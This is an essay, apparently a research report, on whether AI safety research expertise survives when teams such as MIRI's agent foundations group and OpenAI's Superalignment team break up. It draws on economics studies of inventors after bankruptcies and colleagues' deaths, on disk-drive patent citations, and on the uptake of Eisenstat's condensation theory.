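People who leave the field are easy to overlook, because safety groups announce new hires, while a researcher's move to a job in finance usually goes unmentioned on the forums. If ten people lose their posts and four appear in announcements over the next two years, the share who stayed in the field could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. A reader who follows only the announcements will tend to overestimate it.

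The study of scientists' deaths had a similar problem despite much better records. It could identify a star's former trainees only if they later obtained a faculty post, and it could not systematically follow people into industry or to universities abroad. Former co-authors published 20.7 percent less in the subfield, but that figure could include some who gave up research altogether and others who hardly changed what they did.

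To avoid this mistake, an investigator would start from a staff list dated before the closure and trace everyone on it, including those who never posted again. For a team of six, this would take perhaps a week.

Another reason for caution is that reassuring statements often come from the organisation that is closing or reorganising. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations researchers would leave "to continue their work as independent researchers". FHI said that its topics were thriving elsewhere, and OpenAI said that its Preparedness team still existed. Any of these statements may be true, but each organisation had a reason to make it. The new groups also have a reason to claim continuity, because they need staff and donations and benefit from presenting themselves as continuing respected work.

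Demski's post makes it possible to check the newsletter in one case. He had his own motive for saying the research was continuing, since he was asking readers for money. But he had no need to make MIRI's decision look good, and he reported that by August he was an independent researcher with no salary or grant, which the newsletter could not have included in June. He did carry on, and so did Garrabrant. The newsletter's sentence is still only a prediction for anyone else who left the team that June and has not appeared in an announcement since.

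## Whether expertise survives when the team breaks up

Demski and Garrabrant each took what they knew when they left MIRI, but two years passed before Resolution employed them both. Such a break does more damage when expertise belongs to the team, because individuals can take their own skills to any employer, but a team's expertise is lost unless its members move together.

Suppose the imagined team of six produced twelve useful results a year before it closed. If its members joined six different employers and still produced twelve a year between them, the expertise was in the individuals. If they produced nine, a quarter of their output had depended on working together. Research groups seldom leave records good enough to make this comparison. Patents provide such records for inventors, because each one names the people who worked on it and usually the company that employed them. Economists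 have used them to measure what inventors lose when a team breaks up.

### Inventors whose employers went bankrupt

A company's bankruptcy is more like a group's closure than a team member's death is, because it can break up a team while leaving every member able to work. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2023) studied US inventors whose employers filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. The paper appeared in the Review of Financial Studies in 2024.

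The inventors came from 588 public and 363 private companies. The sample included anyone who had worked at the company in the three years before the filing, so people who saw trouble coming and left early still counted. The economists recorded how many patents each inventor applied for each year and how often those patents were later cited, a rough sign of how useful other inventors found them.

Inventors' output was on average 4 to 5 percent lower in the ten years after a bankruptcy than in the ten years before. The fall was largest in the first three to five years. Teams also broke up. In the year of the filing and the year after, an inventor's chance of still working with at least three-quarters of their co-authors from four years earlier dropped by about 20 percentage points, or a third of its usual level.

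The losses were concentrated among people who had worked in teams. Baghai and colleagues measured the share of each inventor's patents that were written with coworkers at the bankrupt company. Inventors who had written none of their patents with these coworkers suffered no clear loss. Compared with them, inventors who had written all of their patents with these coworkers had a further fall of 6 percent in patents and 12 percent in citations per patent. Most of this extra loss disappeared after five or six years.

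Two years after the filing, inventors' teams were as stable as they had been before it, but inventors who had relied on their old colleagues were still producing less. This is consistent with team-specific capital taking years to build. A new colleague may be just as able as the old one but needs time to learn whose doubts to take seriously.

The further fall of 6 percent covers only inventors who went on patenting, and many stopped. Two years after the bankruptcy, inventors who had always worked with colleagues were 12 percentage points less likely to still be patenting than those who never had, a difference equal to 18 percent of the sample average.

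Quitting may therefore account for more of the loss than lower output among those who carried on. The study's figures imply that roughly 73 of every 100 inventors who worked without colleagues were still patenting after two years, against 61 of every 100 who always worked with colleagues. If those in the second group who continued also filed 6 percent fewer patents each, the whole group would file about 21 percent fewer than the first.

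This calculation is rough, and the figure for quitting is the less certain part. Each inventor could stop only once, so the economists could not compare people with their own earlier behaviour as they did for output. People who depend on colleagues may have shorter patenting careers even without a bankruptcy. Some may have kept inventing but kept their work secret instead of patenting it, though Baghai and colleagues saw no obvious reason why a bankruptcy would make team inventors more likely to do this.

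### Ruling out other explanations

Neither bankruptcy nor team membership is random. Companies might have gone bankrupt because their inventors were weak, or weak inventors might have depended on strong colleagues.

The economists' main safeguard was to compare inventors from the same company. Suppose two groups of inventors at a failing firm each file 100 patents in the years before the bankruptcy. One group works alone and the other works in teams. Afterwards the first group files 98 and the second files 92. A cut in the research budget or falling demand for the firm's technology would affect both groups, so it can't easily explain why the team inventors filed six fewer. The economists also compared each inventor with their own earlier record. If team inventors had been less able all along, they would have filed fewer patents before the bankruptcy too.

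Before the bankruptcy, team inventors were at least as productive as the others. The output of the two groups also moved in parallel over that period, which makes it less likely that team inventors were already in decline.

Baghai and colleagues repeated the analysis on narrower groups. Among the top tenth of inventors by number of patents, those who had worked in teams still lost more patents than the others. The extra fall in citations was no longer statistically clear in that group, but it was clear when they widened the group to the top half. Team inventors also lost more at companies that spent relatively little on research, where poor inventors were unlikely to have caused the bankruptcy.

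The estimated loss for team inventors hardly changed when the economists accounted for years of service. Long service could also have explained the loss, because people who stay at a company for years write more patents with their colleagues and learn more about its software, equipment and procedures. A bankruptcy makes much of that company-specific knowledge useless.

These checks make it hard to attribute the results to weak inventors or failing companies, but they show less clearly what the team inventors lost. A project that needs four people stops when two of them leave, even if all four could work just as well with strangers. Some of the early fall may therefore have come from unfinished projects, which would matter less in the long run than a lasting loss of shared understanding. Baghai and colleagues acknowledged that they could not assign bankruptcies or teams at random and that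 other interpretations were possible.

### What kept teams together

What happened to the company afterwards made a large difference. Baghai and colleagues could establish the outcome for 526 companies that had first filed for reorganisation under US bankruptcy law. The table compares each outcome with the others.

| What became of the company | Companies | Did teams hold together? | Extra loss for inventors who had relied on colleagues |
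|---|---|---|---|
| It went into liquidation | 178 | Much less often | About double the average |
| It carried on independently | 221 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A financial investor bought it | 36 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| An industrial company bought it | 91 | More often | None |

Inventors who had relied on colleagues suffered no extra loss when an industrial company bought their bankrupt employer. The bankruptcy still disrupted their work, but they more often kept working with the same people. This is some of the best evidence that a team's expertise can survive the end of the organisation that employed it.

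FHI's closure most resembles a liquidation, because no employer remained. OpenAI's dissolved teams are closer to the companies that carried on, where some colleagues stayed and others left. None of the closures since 2024 clearly resembles an industrial purchase, in which another organisation takes over the whole group at once. Resolution came closest when it hired several agent foundations researchers together, but MIRI's team had already been apart for two years.

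Inventors could also stay together by moving to the same new employer. Pairs were more likely to do this if they had written a larger share of their patents together or if their joint patents had attracted more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in how much a pair had worked together raised the chance of a joint move by 40 percent of its average level.

Baghai and colleagues concluded that pairs of inventors limit the losses from bankruptcy by moving to a new employer together. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured which pairs moved together but did not report how much those pairs went on to produce. Part of it comes from differences in how strongly states enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. In states where courts enforced these clauses strongly, pairs were less likely to move together, and inventors who had relied on colleagues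 lost more output.

California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so researchers who leave OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, are in a better position than many of the inventors in the study. Confidentiality duties may still restrict what they can use in a new job. If they want to stay together, their main difficulty is finding an employer that wants to hire several of them and can afford to.

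### When a co-inventor dies

A death is a cleaner test of how much one colleague matters to another, because the two cannot work together again. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined US patent and tax records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 people who died at 60 or younger.

The economists matched each inventor who died with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents by the date of the death. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the inventors who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths before the deaths.

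Eight years after losing a co-inventor, survivors were earning about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower. The gap opened gradually, perhaps because projects take years to become patents and the survivors were still finishing earlier work. Closures may be similar, since the first papers after a team breaks up mostly report work it did while it was together. Two years of publications may therefore be too few to reveal a loss.

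The loss was limited to people who had worked directly with the inventor who died. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at other inventors in the same company, mostly to see whether the death had disrupted the whole workplace. These coworkers lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly. The death also had no clear effect on people who had worked with the dead inventor's co-inventors but never with the dead inventor.

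Survivors lost more if they had worked with the dead inventor for longer, more recently, or on a larger share of their patents. Jaravel and colleagues took this as evidence that team-specific capital builds up as people finish projects together. Their results did not fit the alternative theory that some pairs are a good match from the start. If they are right, a survivor can in principle build the same kind of relationship with somebody new, though it will take several projects. Under the strict definition, such knowledge is irreplaceable only if the field needs it before the new pair can rebuild it.

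Most of the lost patents were ones the two people would have written together. Survivors' patenting fell by about 9 percent over the whole period after the death, but by only about 3 percent when the economists excluded patents shared with the dead inventor.

The 9 percent would overstate the loss from a closure if former colleagues can still work together, as inventors often do. Jaravel and colleagues took teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and looked at the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. About 30 percent of those patents included another member of the 2002 team. The share was still about 22 percent among patents with a different owner, which usually means a different employer.

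Inventors also suffered more clearly when the colleague they lost had similar or higher earnings; losing a lower-paid colleague usually had no clear effect. Junior members may therefore lose the most when a closure separates a team. The public record mostly covers the leaders, so anyone who checks only what became of them could conclude that the break-up did little harm.

### Employers that filled the gap

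*Inventor Teams, Invention Quality, and Occupational Contexts* (Dorner, Gaessler and colleagues, 2019), a study of German inventors, shows why losing a collaborator can be serious in one workplace and harmless in another. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that a co-inventor's death cut survivors' patenting by about 5 percent, with no clear recovery over five years. They wrote that part of the knowledge, perhaps the tacit part, "seems to be lost forever".

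The same five researchers reached a less gloomy conclusion when they separated colleagues from outsiders. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2026) used 845 unexpected deaths of inventors and social security records showing exactly where each inventor worked. About 3,500 inventors had patented with one of the deceased in the ten years before the death. As in the American study, they were compared with inventors who had worked with similar people who were still alive.

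Survivors who lost a co-inventor at their own workplace produced about as many patents as before. Survivors who lost one elsewhere produced fewer, with a fall of 8 percent according to the paper's introduction and 12 percent according to its results. The researchers suspected that colleagues at the same workplace had mattered less, so they looked separately at co-inventors who had complementary knowledge, many contacts or a recent history of joint work. Losing such a person from the same workplace still had no clear effect.

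Poege and colleagues think employers made up for the loss by hiring replacements and keeping good records. They measured record-keeping indirectly, by how often a company's patents built on its earlier patents by entirely different inventors, since staff at such companies can evidently use knowledge they didn't create. They measured hiring by how many of a company's inventors had joined in the past year. A colleague's death substantially reduced survivors' output at companies that were weak on both measures, but survivors' output rose at companies that were strong on both.

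The extra patents fit this explanation. Survivors wrote more patents that built on the company's own earlier work at companies with good record-keeping, and more patents with new colleagues at companies that hired a lot. But losing a highly productive colleague still reduced survivors' output.

Some people are also hard to replace because of whom they connect. Dorner and colleagues describe a study of 122 star bioscientists who died, in which co-authors' output fell by up to 11 percent after the loss of an average star and up to 49 percent after the loss of one who had linked otherwise separate groups. If only one member of a safety team knows both the company's engineers and the outside researchers, losing that person may do more harm than losing several others.

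German companies could replace a lost colleague, but they wanted the work to continue, so their experience does not show that AI safety closures are harmless. An employer that dissolves a team has usually decided not to keep it as it was, and an institute that has shut cannot hire anyone. Oxford's hiring freeze had put FHI in much the same position even before it closed.

The German results are more encouraging about people who scatter. About 60 percent of the outside collaborators were former colleagues. Losing one of them hurt about as much as losing an outside collaborator who had never worked at the same place, which suggests that former colleagues kept helping each other after they separated. Members of a closed safety team could do the same if their new employers let them. That is easier for two people at universities than for one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, which are competitors.

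### Where Superalignment's people went

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case in AI safety, but it is difficult to establish how many of its members left. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 staff working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained, but he was counting a wider group than Superalignment.

Pavel Izmailov, a former member whose job at OpenAI ended in May 2024, joined Anthropic, as Leike did. Izmailov's CV described his new work as scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In February 2025, John Schulman, one of the leavers Goldman named, joined a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

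By Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI kept about 53 percent of its AGI safety staff. If his count included Leike and Izmailov, at least 60 percent of the group were either still at OpenAI or doing alignment research at Anthropic. The share who stayed in the field could be much higher, because the other dozen or so who left may also have taken safety jobs, or somewhat lower, because some who stayed at OpenAI may have moved to unrelated work.

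How much of the team's shared knowledge survived depends partly on whether people went to the same place. The departing members Goldman named included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. If most of them followed Leike to Anthropic, they could have rebuilt much of their old team there, but if they went to different companies, each kept only their own skills and whatever contact competitors allow.

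Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and attributed them to "people sort of individually giving up". But people who resign separately can still end up at the same company, as Leike and Izmailov did at Anthropic. If they worked together there, their moves preserved at least one working relationship that OpenAI had lost.

Those who stayed at OpenAI did not necessarily keep working together either, because some had moved to other teams. In the German study, survivors stayed in the same workplace and their employer often found them new collaborators. We can't tell from a headcount whether OpenAI did as much for its remaining safety researchers.

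Personal pages help with tracing people, but they can be out of date or change without notice. Izmailov's website first listed his next employer as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but he later replaced it with Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member, still listed OpenAI as his affiliation for a time after he left.

### What became of the team's research

The Superalignment team's three main lines of research were scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated interpretability. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how far it surpasses that supervisor. Automated interpretability uses AI models to help explain what happens inside other models.

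Work on scalable oversight continued after the team broke up, since Izmailov's job at Anthropic was in that area. Some of the team's work probably also continued inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo said former members could pursue similar projects there, but he did not say which of the three lines of work those projects belonged to.

Continued research on a team's topic is weak evidence that the team's expertise survived, because a new group at another company could, for example, run weak-to-strong experiments from Superalignment's papers alone. Better evidence would be a former member avoiding a method in a later paper because the old team had learned, but not published, that it did not work.

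Publications from OpenAI are also an unreliable guide to what its researchers can still do. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, a fall in the number of safety papers from OpenAI could mean that its researchers had lost expertise, or only that the company had become more cautious about sharing their work.

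Better resources after a break-up could hide a loss of expertise. If Leike had more computing power at Anthropic than at OpenAI, he and his new colleagues might publish more than before even though the old team's shared habits were gone. Suppose a group of former members published eight papers in the year before the closure and ten in the second year after it. If better models and more computing power would have let the old team publish twelve in that second year, the break-up reduced that year's output by two papers, even though the group published more than it had before the closure.

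Judging whether expertise survived a breakup requires an estimate of what the team would have done if it had stayed together. Baghai and colleagues estimated this for bankrupt companies by comparing team inventors with others at the same company, and Jaravel and colleagues did it by matching each inventor who died with a similar one who was still alive. Superalignment has no such match. The closest are safety teams at other AI companies, but they had different computing budgets and publication rules, and some of them may have hired Superalignment's former members.

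Even with a well-matched comparison team, a study might not detect a loss of the size found among inventors. Suppose 30 researchers together publish 60 papers a year. A 6 percent fall would be fewer than four papers, but if papers come out more or less at random, the yearly total would commonly vary by about eight in either direction without any closure. Baghai and colleagues had about 160,000 yearly observations of inventors, while OpenAI's entire AGI safety staff would supply 30 a year.

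## Whether published work stays usable without the group that made it

When a team breaks up, its members may produce less, but their published papers remain available. The view that closures mostly redistribute knowledge depends on those papers staying usable, and some people doubt that outsiders can make full use of a paper once the group that wrote it has gone. A researcher who builds on another group's method can write to the group, visit it, or watch what it does next. After a closure, the researcher still has the paper and may be able to find one of its authors, but can no longer watch the group at work.

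### Disk drive patents after the company left

Patents are useful here too, because they are public and their text does not change when the company that filed them shuts. In *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (2007), the management researchers Hoetker and Agarwal followed 57 companies that made hard disk drives, 40 of which left the industry between 1977 and 1997. They did not count a takeover as leaving, since the buyer might have kept the work going. Nineteen of the 40 carried on in other businesses, but their patenting on disk drives fell by 93 percent, so their disk drive research had more or less ended too.

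The companies held 5,179 disk drive patents. For each patent, Hoetker and Agarwal counted how many patents from other companies cited it in each year after the application, up to 1999. This gave them 43,161 yearly observations, with an average of 0.55 citations each. They left out companies' citations of their own patents. Companies that have left the industry can hardly add such citations, so counting them would have exaggerated the loss.

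The companies that later stopped making disk drives had not been producing worse patents than the survivors. While these companies were still in the business, others cited their patents about as often as survivors' patents of the same age. The one clear difference was two years after application, when their patents had 0.74 citations, against 0.59 for survivors' patents.

After a company left, its patents received 18 to 40 percent fewer citations than patents of the same age from surviving companies. The gap lasted until the patents were about eleven years old and then faded. By then, other companies had probably absorbed what was useful in them and passed it on in their own patents. If the same is true of research papers, a closure harms a group's newest work most.

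These raw figures compare different patents from different companies. Hoetker and Agarwal also built a statistical model that accounts for the company, the year of application, the patent's age and several other characteristics. If a company has 100 average patents, the model predicts that other companies will cite them about 55 times a year while the company is active and about 50 times a year after it leaves, a fall of 9 percent. A simpler version of the model gives a fall of about 6 percent.

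Other companies therefore kept using most of what they had used before. Prairietek, for instance, made disk drives for only five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations from later patents in the eight years after the company left the industry.

### A working company as a template

Hoetker and Agarwal think citations fell because a patent leaves out much of what another company needs to build on it. While the inventing company is active, competitors can see which inventions it turns into products, which lines of research it drops and how it gets around obstacles. Hoetker and Agarwal call such a company a template, a working example that others can keep consulting while they try to reproduce or extend its work.

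The imagined team of six could also have set an example for others to follow. Its paper reports two methods that work. If the team spends the next year developing one and drops the other, an attentive outsider will suspect that the dropped method has a problem. If the team closes a month after publication, outsiders never see that choice, and the two methods look equally promising.

If the idea is right, the loss should be largest for inventions that are hard to understand without watching the company. Hoetker and Agarwal found larger losses for patents from older companies, which have had longer to develop their own ways of working, and for patents that built heavily on the company's earlier inventions. They also expected larger losses for patents that combined many technologies, but found no such effect in their main model.

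Each additional inventor on a patent was associated with 3.4 percent more citations while the company was active, but 1.6 percent fewer after it left. A patent with five inventors would get about 14 percent more citations than one with a single inventor while the company was active, and about 6 percent fewer afterwards. This result matters most for closures, because it could easily have gone the other way. Other companies might have been expected to use a large team's invention more once the team scattered, since there would be more people in the industry to ask about it.

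Hoetker and Agarwal's explanation is, in effect, team-specific capital. Large teams of specialists have more of it, and another company can hire one or two members but will rarely hire the whole team.

Former staff were easy to find. Disk drive designers told earlier researchers that "workers remain the same, they just shift periodically from company to company". Yet Hoetker and Agarwal found no rise in other companies' citations of a company's work in the months after it left the industry, when its people should have had the best chance to spread what they knew. They suggest that hiring someone may help more while that person's old employer is still operating and can be observed.

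This casts some doubt on the view that a field keeps a group's knowledge as long as it keeps the people. But Hoetker and Agarwal did not follow individual engineers, so they could not check whether a patent did better when its inventors stayed in the industry.

### Other reasons why citations might fall

Citations were normal until a company left, then dropped. Companies might have left because their technology was poor, but that doesn't explain the drop, because poor technology would have kept citations low before they left too.

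Competitors might also have taken the departure as a sign that the technology had no future, or stopped worrying that the company would sue them for using an invention without citing it. Hoetker and Agarwal could not rule out either explanation for the overall fall. In their simpler model, however, they found a fall of about 9 percent among companies that had other businesses and so still existed and could still sue. They also argued that a bad reputation or a lower risk of lawsuits should affect all of a company's patents equally, but the loss was larger for patents with more inventors.

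That argument is good, but a loss of publicity could also explain the pattern. An active company's engineers give talks and its salespeople show off new drives, perhaps most of all the ones that took a large team to develop. When the company leaves, competitors may hear less about those inventions. Citations would then fall in the same pattern even if every engineer who read the patent understood it perfectly. The remedy would be different too, since somebody would only need to remind people that the work exists.

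Citations are an imperfect measure of use. US law requires inventors to list the earlier work they know of, but patent examiners add any citations they think are missing, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor had read the older patent. Examiners probably account for most citations in the first two years or so, before the patent office has granted the patent. A company may also hide that it learned from a patent, or cite one that taught it nothing. A fall in citations doesn't show whether other companies tried to use the invention and failed or never tried.

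The loss could be smaller for research papers than for patents, because a company has reason to reveal no more in a patent than the law requires, while most researchers want readers to understand their papers. But Hoetker and Agarwal studied only written knowledge, and they suspected that unwritten knowledge would suffer more. They proposed that governments require companies to record their knowledge as a condition of public funding. Grantmakers in AI safety could ask the same of the groups they support, which would be easiest while a group still has staff.

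### The agent foundations researchers since June 2024

Nobody seems to have collected similar data on AI safety papers. MIRI's agent foundations team is a good case to examine instead, because several former members have kept publishing and other people have tried to build on their work.

Outsiders could see little of the team's work even before the team ended. MIRI had kept much of its research from 2017 to 2020 unpublished, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was the first since July 2022. In it, MIRI announced that public communication and policy change had become its top priority, though it was still supporting various technical research programmes. Two months later it dropped agent foundations. When a group this private closes, other researchers lose less of an example to follow than they would if it had worked in the open.

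Money was short at first for Demski and other former MIRI researchers. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network that later ran the month-long seminar, applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, and it looked as if they would have to apply separately. The mentor profile *Abram Demski*, from the alignment research training programme MATS, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, so the network did take on at least one of them.

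Demski had hoped to work more openly, and he partly succeeded. In his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he reported that he had supervised four less experienced researchers in spring 2025, and that their weekly meetings had continued and anyone interested could ask to join. Two of the four became co-authors of a paper he had drafted in 2024 about when one intelligent system can trust another. An outsider could now watch a former member of the team at work most weeks, which had hardly been possible at MIRI.

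He also recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos that would explain the research, but admitted that he was bad at this part of the work. The recordings may contain much of the discussion that papers leave out. Until somebody edits or posts them, they are useful only to people who know to ask him for them.

The seminar had a similar weakness. Participants held whiteboard discussions instead of writing papers, so it left little for people who had not attended. AFFINE found that a month later, the average participant was still in contact with about seven others.

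MIRI's older published work has also stayed in use. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* advertised a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in a series, for about 35 people. The topics included logical induction, which Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. The field is small, though, so many of the people who use a paper can probably also talk to someone who helped write it.

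### A new theory of concepts

*Condensation: a theory of concepts*, which Sam Eisenstat presented at a conference in 2025, is one of the most discussed works by a former member. It is about why different minds might divide the world into the same concepts. If an AI system used roughly the same concepts as people, they would have a better chance of understanding what it was thinking.

Demski explained the theory in *Condensation* (2025), a post for readers who did not want to start with the mathematics. He compared it to running an information desk. The clerks remember nothing and look everything up in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor arrives with several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with any of them. The aim is to arrange the information so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

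Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and about animal populations. Both subjects need differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on them, a clerk who gets both questions carries the chapter twice. A third notebook, labeled with both subjects, is a better place for the chapter. Having to answer several questions at once therefore pushes the information into separate, reusable pieces, which are the concepts in this theory. Ordinary data compression doesn't do this, because it makes the whole file as short as possible even if nobody can then find anything in it.

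One reader of Eisenstat's paper worked through a small numerical example. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. A computer then picks three words at random from that topic, each either "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Each word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

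If each word has its own notebook, a clerk who has to report the first two words fetches four bits, even though the words contain only three bits between them because they always share a topic. If a separate notebook records the topic, the clerk fetches three bits, one for the topic and one for each word. But if the topic notebook is labeled for only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, and the clerk fetches four bits again.

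An arrangement of information is perfect if a clerk using it to answer any combination of questions never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that a concept from one perfect arrangement, together with all the more general concepts above it, is enough to work out the corresponding part of any other perfect arrangement of the same information. A weaker version covers nearly perfect arrangements. Two people who organise their knowledge well enough could then translate between their concepts, even if they had never spoken.

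Demski was enthusiastic about the theory but pointed out its limits. For some information, no arrangement is close to perfect, and the theory ignores how long it takes to work out an answer once the clerk has the notebooks. He also found the rule about fetching every labelled notebook artificial and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

### What it took to learn the theory from text

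Condensation is a fairly hard test of whether people can learn from a paper alone. It was new in 2025, and MIRI's team no longer existed, so readers could not watch an established group use it.

The reader with the three-word example tried to get the theory running on a computer, spent what they called "a slightly embarrassing amount of time" on it, and published a long account in April 2026. The paper has about forty pages of mathematics and explains how to recognise a good arrangement, but it gives no procedure for finding one.

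The reader first trained a very small language model on the three-word data. They could tell the topic from the model's internal activity with perfect accuracy, so the model had learned the right concept. The theory also needs a label for which words the concept is about, and nothing in the model showed this. The reader found the right label by measuring which words were statistically associated with the concept. The more obvious method, deleting the concept and seeing which of the model's predictions get worse, gives the wrong label because the model has no information about the topic until it has processed the first word, so the first word appears unrelated to the topic.

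The reader then compared several ways of extracting concepts from language models, scoring each by how much information a clerk would have to fetch. One was the sparse autoencoder, a common tool that describes a model's activity with a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, it got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. But it did worse than an older statistical method on a task where the model had to remember which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder had used up its features on single words, while the older method had split the 50 words into broad groups.

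This was a real use of the theory, and the reader believed that nobody had calculated such scores before. The post mentions no help from Eisenstat, but it shows that the reader brought a lot to the paper. The reader had already written about two neighbouring theories, knew the standard tools for studying language models, had seen the discussion under Demski's post, and used Claude, an AI model, to write most of the code.

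The reader was also unsure about much of the result. The method involved about a dozen choices, and the reader could not justify all of them. The experiments did not test Eisenstat's main claim, that good arrangements must match. The reader suggested testing it by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they found the same concepts.

These difficulties might have remained even if the group had still been around to ask. Eisenstat's paper probably gives no procedure because nobody had a good one. Talking to him might have saved the reader some time on the choices, but he probably had no method to pass on. Whether a closure is to blame for what a paper lacks depends partly on whether the group ever knew it.

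Others also got new results from the paper. In *A summary of Condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) used an example of points that fall into clusters on a plane to explain when good arrangements exist. Roughly, people must be able to work out what several things have in common from any one of them. The three-word example meets this condition because the word "cat" alone shows that the topic is animals.

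Gillen and Chiang then compared condensation with a similar theory, natural latents. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one person can be sure that her concept can be worked out from whatever concepts another person uses. Eisenstat had noted the resemblance in his paper, but nobody had done the mathematics. Gillen and Chiang proved that the main agreement result about natural latents is a special case of the one about condensation. They were not complete outsiders, however, since Gillen had once belonged to a different research team at MIRI, according to his profile.

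### How much depended on reaching the author

At least seven posts explain or extend Eisenstat's paper. In five, the writer passes on something Eisenstat had said or had not yet published, or thanks him for reading a draft. The exceptions are the post by the reader who wrote the code and Gillen and Chiang's summary.

People usually talk to an author who is friendly and easy to find, even if they could manage alone, so the count does not prove that the five writers needed him. Looking at what they got from him is more useful.

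In one case it was the solution to a known flaw. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, a set of notes by Gillen, describes a version of the theory in which each concept is a piece of computer text. This version fails on some very simple data, such as a thousand random digits that each have a 70 percent chance of being 1 and are otherwise 0. A good compression program needs only about 881 bits to store them, because the digits are partly predictable. But if every digit has its own piece of text, each piece takes at least one bit, so the total is at least a thousand. This version therefore either ignores the 70 percent pattern or lumps together digits that should be separate.

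Gillen wrote that Eisenstat had an approach, "maybe unfinished, unpublished", that would help. A general program at the top would predict how likely each piece of text was, and the score would depend on that probability instead of the text's length. Anyone can now learn the idea from Gillen's notes, even if Eisenstat never publishes it. Demski separately described a similar remedy in January 2026, in a second post on condensation that grew out of conversations with Eisenstat. Contact with Eisenstat thus led to two public descriptions of the idea.

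In another case, a researcher working out the details of the computer-text version reported Eisenstat's claim that the concepts in any two nearly perfect arrangements can be paired one to one. The researcher had proved parts of this for two particular cases but had not worked through a complete proof, and suspected that the full result needed an extra assumption. Someone who could not ask Eisenstat would not know whether he had used one.

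Eisenstat has since written *Research directions in condensation* (2026), which sets out open problems and defines nearly perfect arrangements. He admits that he has defined the idea somewhat differently in different places and that "there isn't yet a good reference for this". He describes the consequences informally, without stating the theorems in full or proving them. He also encourages anyone making a serious effort on one of the problems to contact him.

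One of those problems soon had at least a partial answer. Eisenstat had asked how his new definition related to the original score, the amount of information a clerk must fetch. In *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a participant in an Iliad research fellowship proved that a good enough score guarantees two of the definition's three conditions. The reverse holds only if one of the conditions is made stricter. Because Eisenstat had published the question, a newcomer could take it up from the text. But Eisenstat and the newcomer's mentor also commented on a draft, so they had a good chance of catching any mistake.

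Smaller misunderstandings get corrected in the same way. Under Demski's first post, one reader wondered whether the best arrangement was just one notebook per question, which would have made the theory largely pointless. Someone replied that it usually was not and recommended working through the examples in Eisenstat's paper. The exchange is public, so anyone with the same doubt can find the answer without having to ask.

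The case therefore supports the redistribution view, but only for closures where people remain reachable afterward. MIRI's team ended, but Eisenstat, Demski and others stayed in the field and answered questions. Disk drive engineers also stayed in their industry, yet other companies made less use of the patents. However, the engineers' new employers were competitors with little reason to help outsiders. Former Superalignment researchers at rival AI companies may be closer to the engineers' position than to Eisenstat's.

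If Eisenstat became unreachable, others could still continue his work from the written record. With AI models, a missing proof may be easy to re-create once somebody has an exact statement of the theorem. The statement could take longer to recover, because a newcomer would first have to work out which definitions Eisenstat had meant to keep.

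## Unwritten and secret work, and what it costs to rebuild

Readers could develop Eisenstat's theory because he had published the mathematics. Other groups publish much less, either because nobody finds time to write the work up or because the group keeps it secret. After a closure, anyone who needs that knowledge and can't get it from a former member has to work it out again. The harm then depends on how much of the work was never public and how hard it is to re-create.

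### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of the institute's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected that to make AI safer.

Soares thought MIRI's ideas were still too rough to help outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the same ideas in a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares therefore thought MIRI would make more progress by doing research than by explaining half-finished ideas.

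Soares also worried that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. Some mathematical ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find. Researchers who worried about this held back, and they reported thinking more freely at "closed" retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

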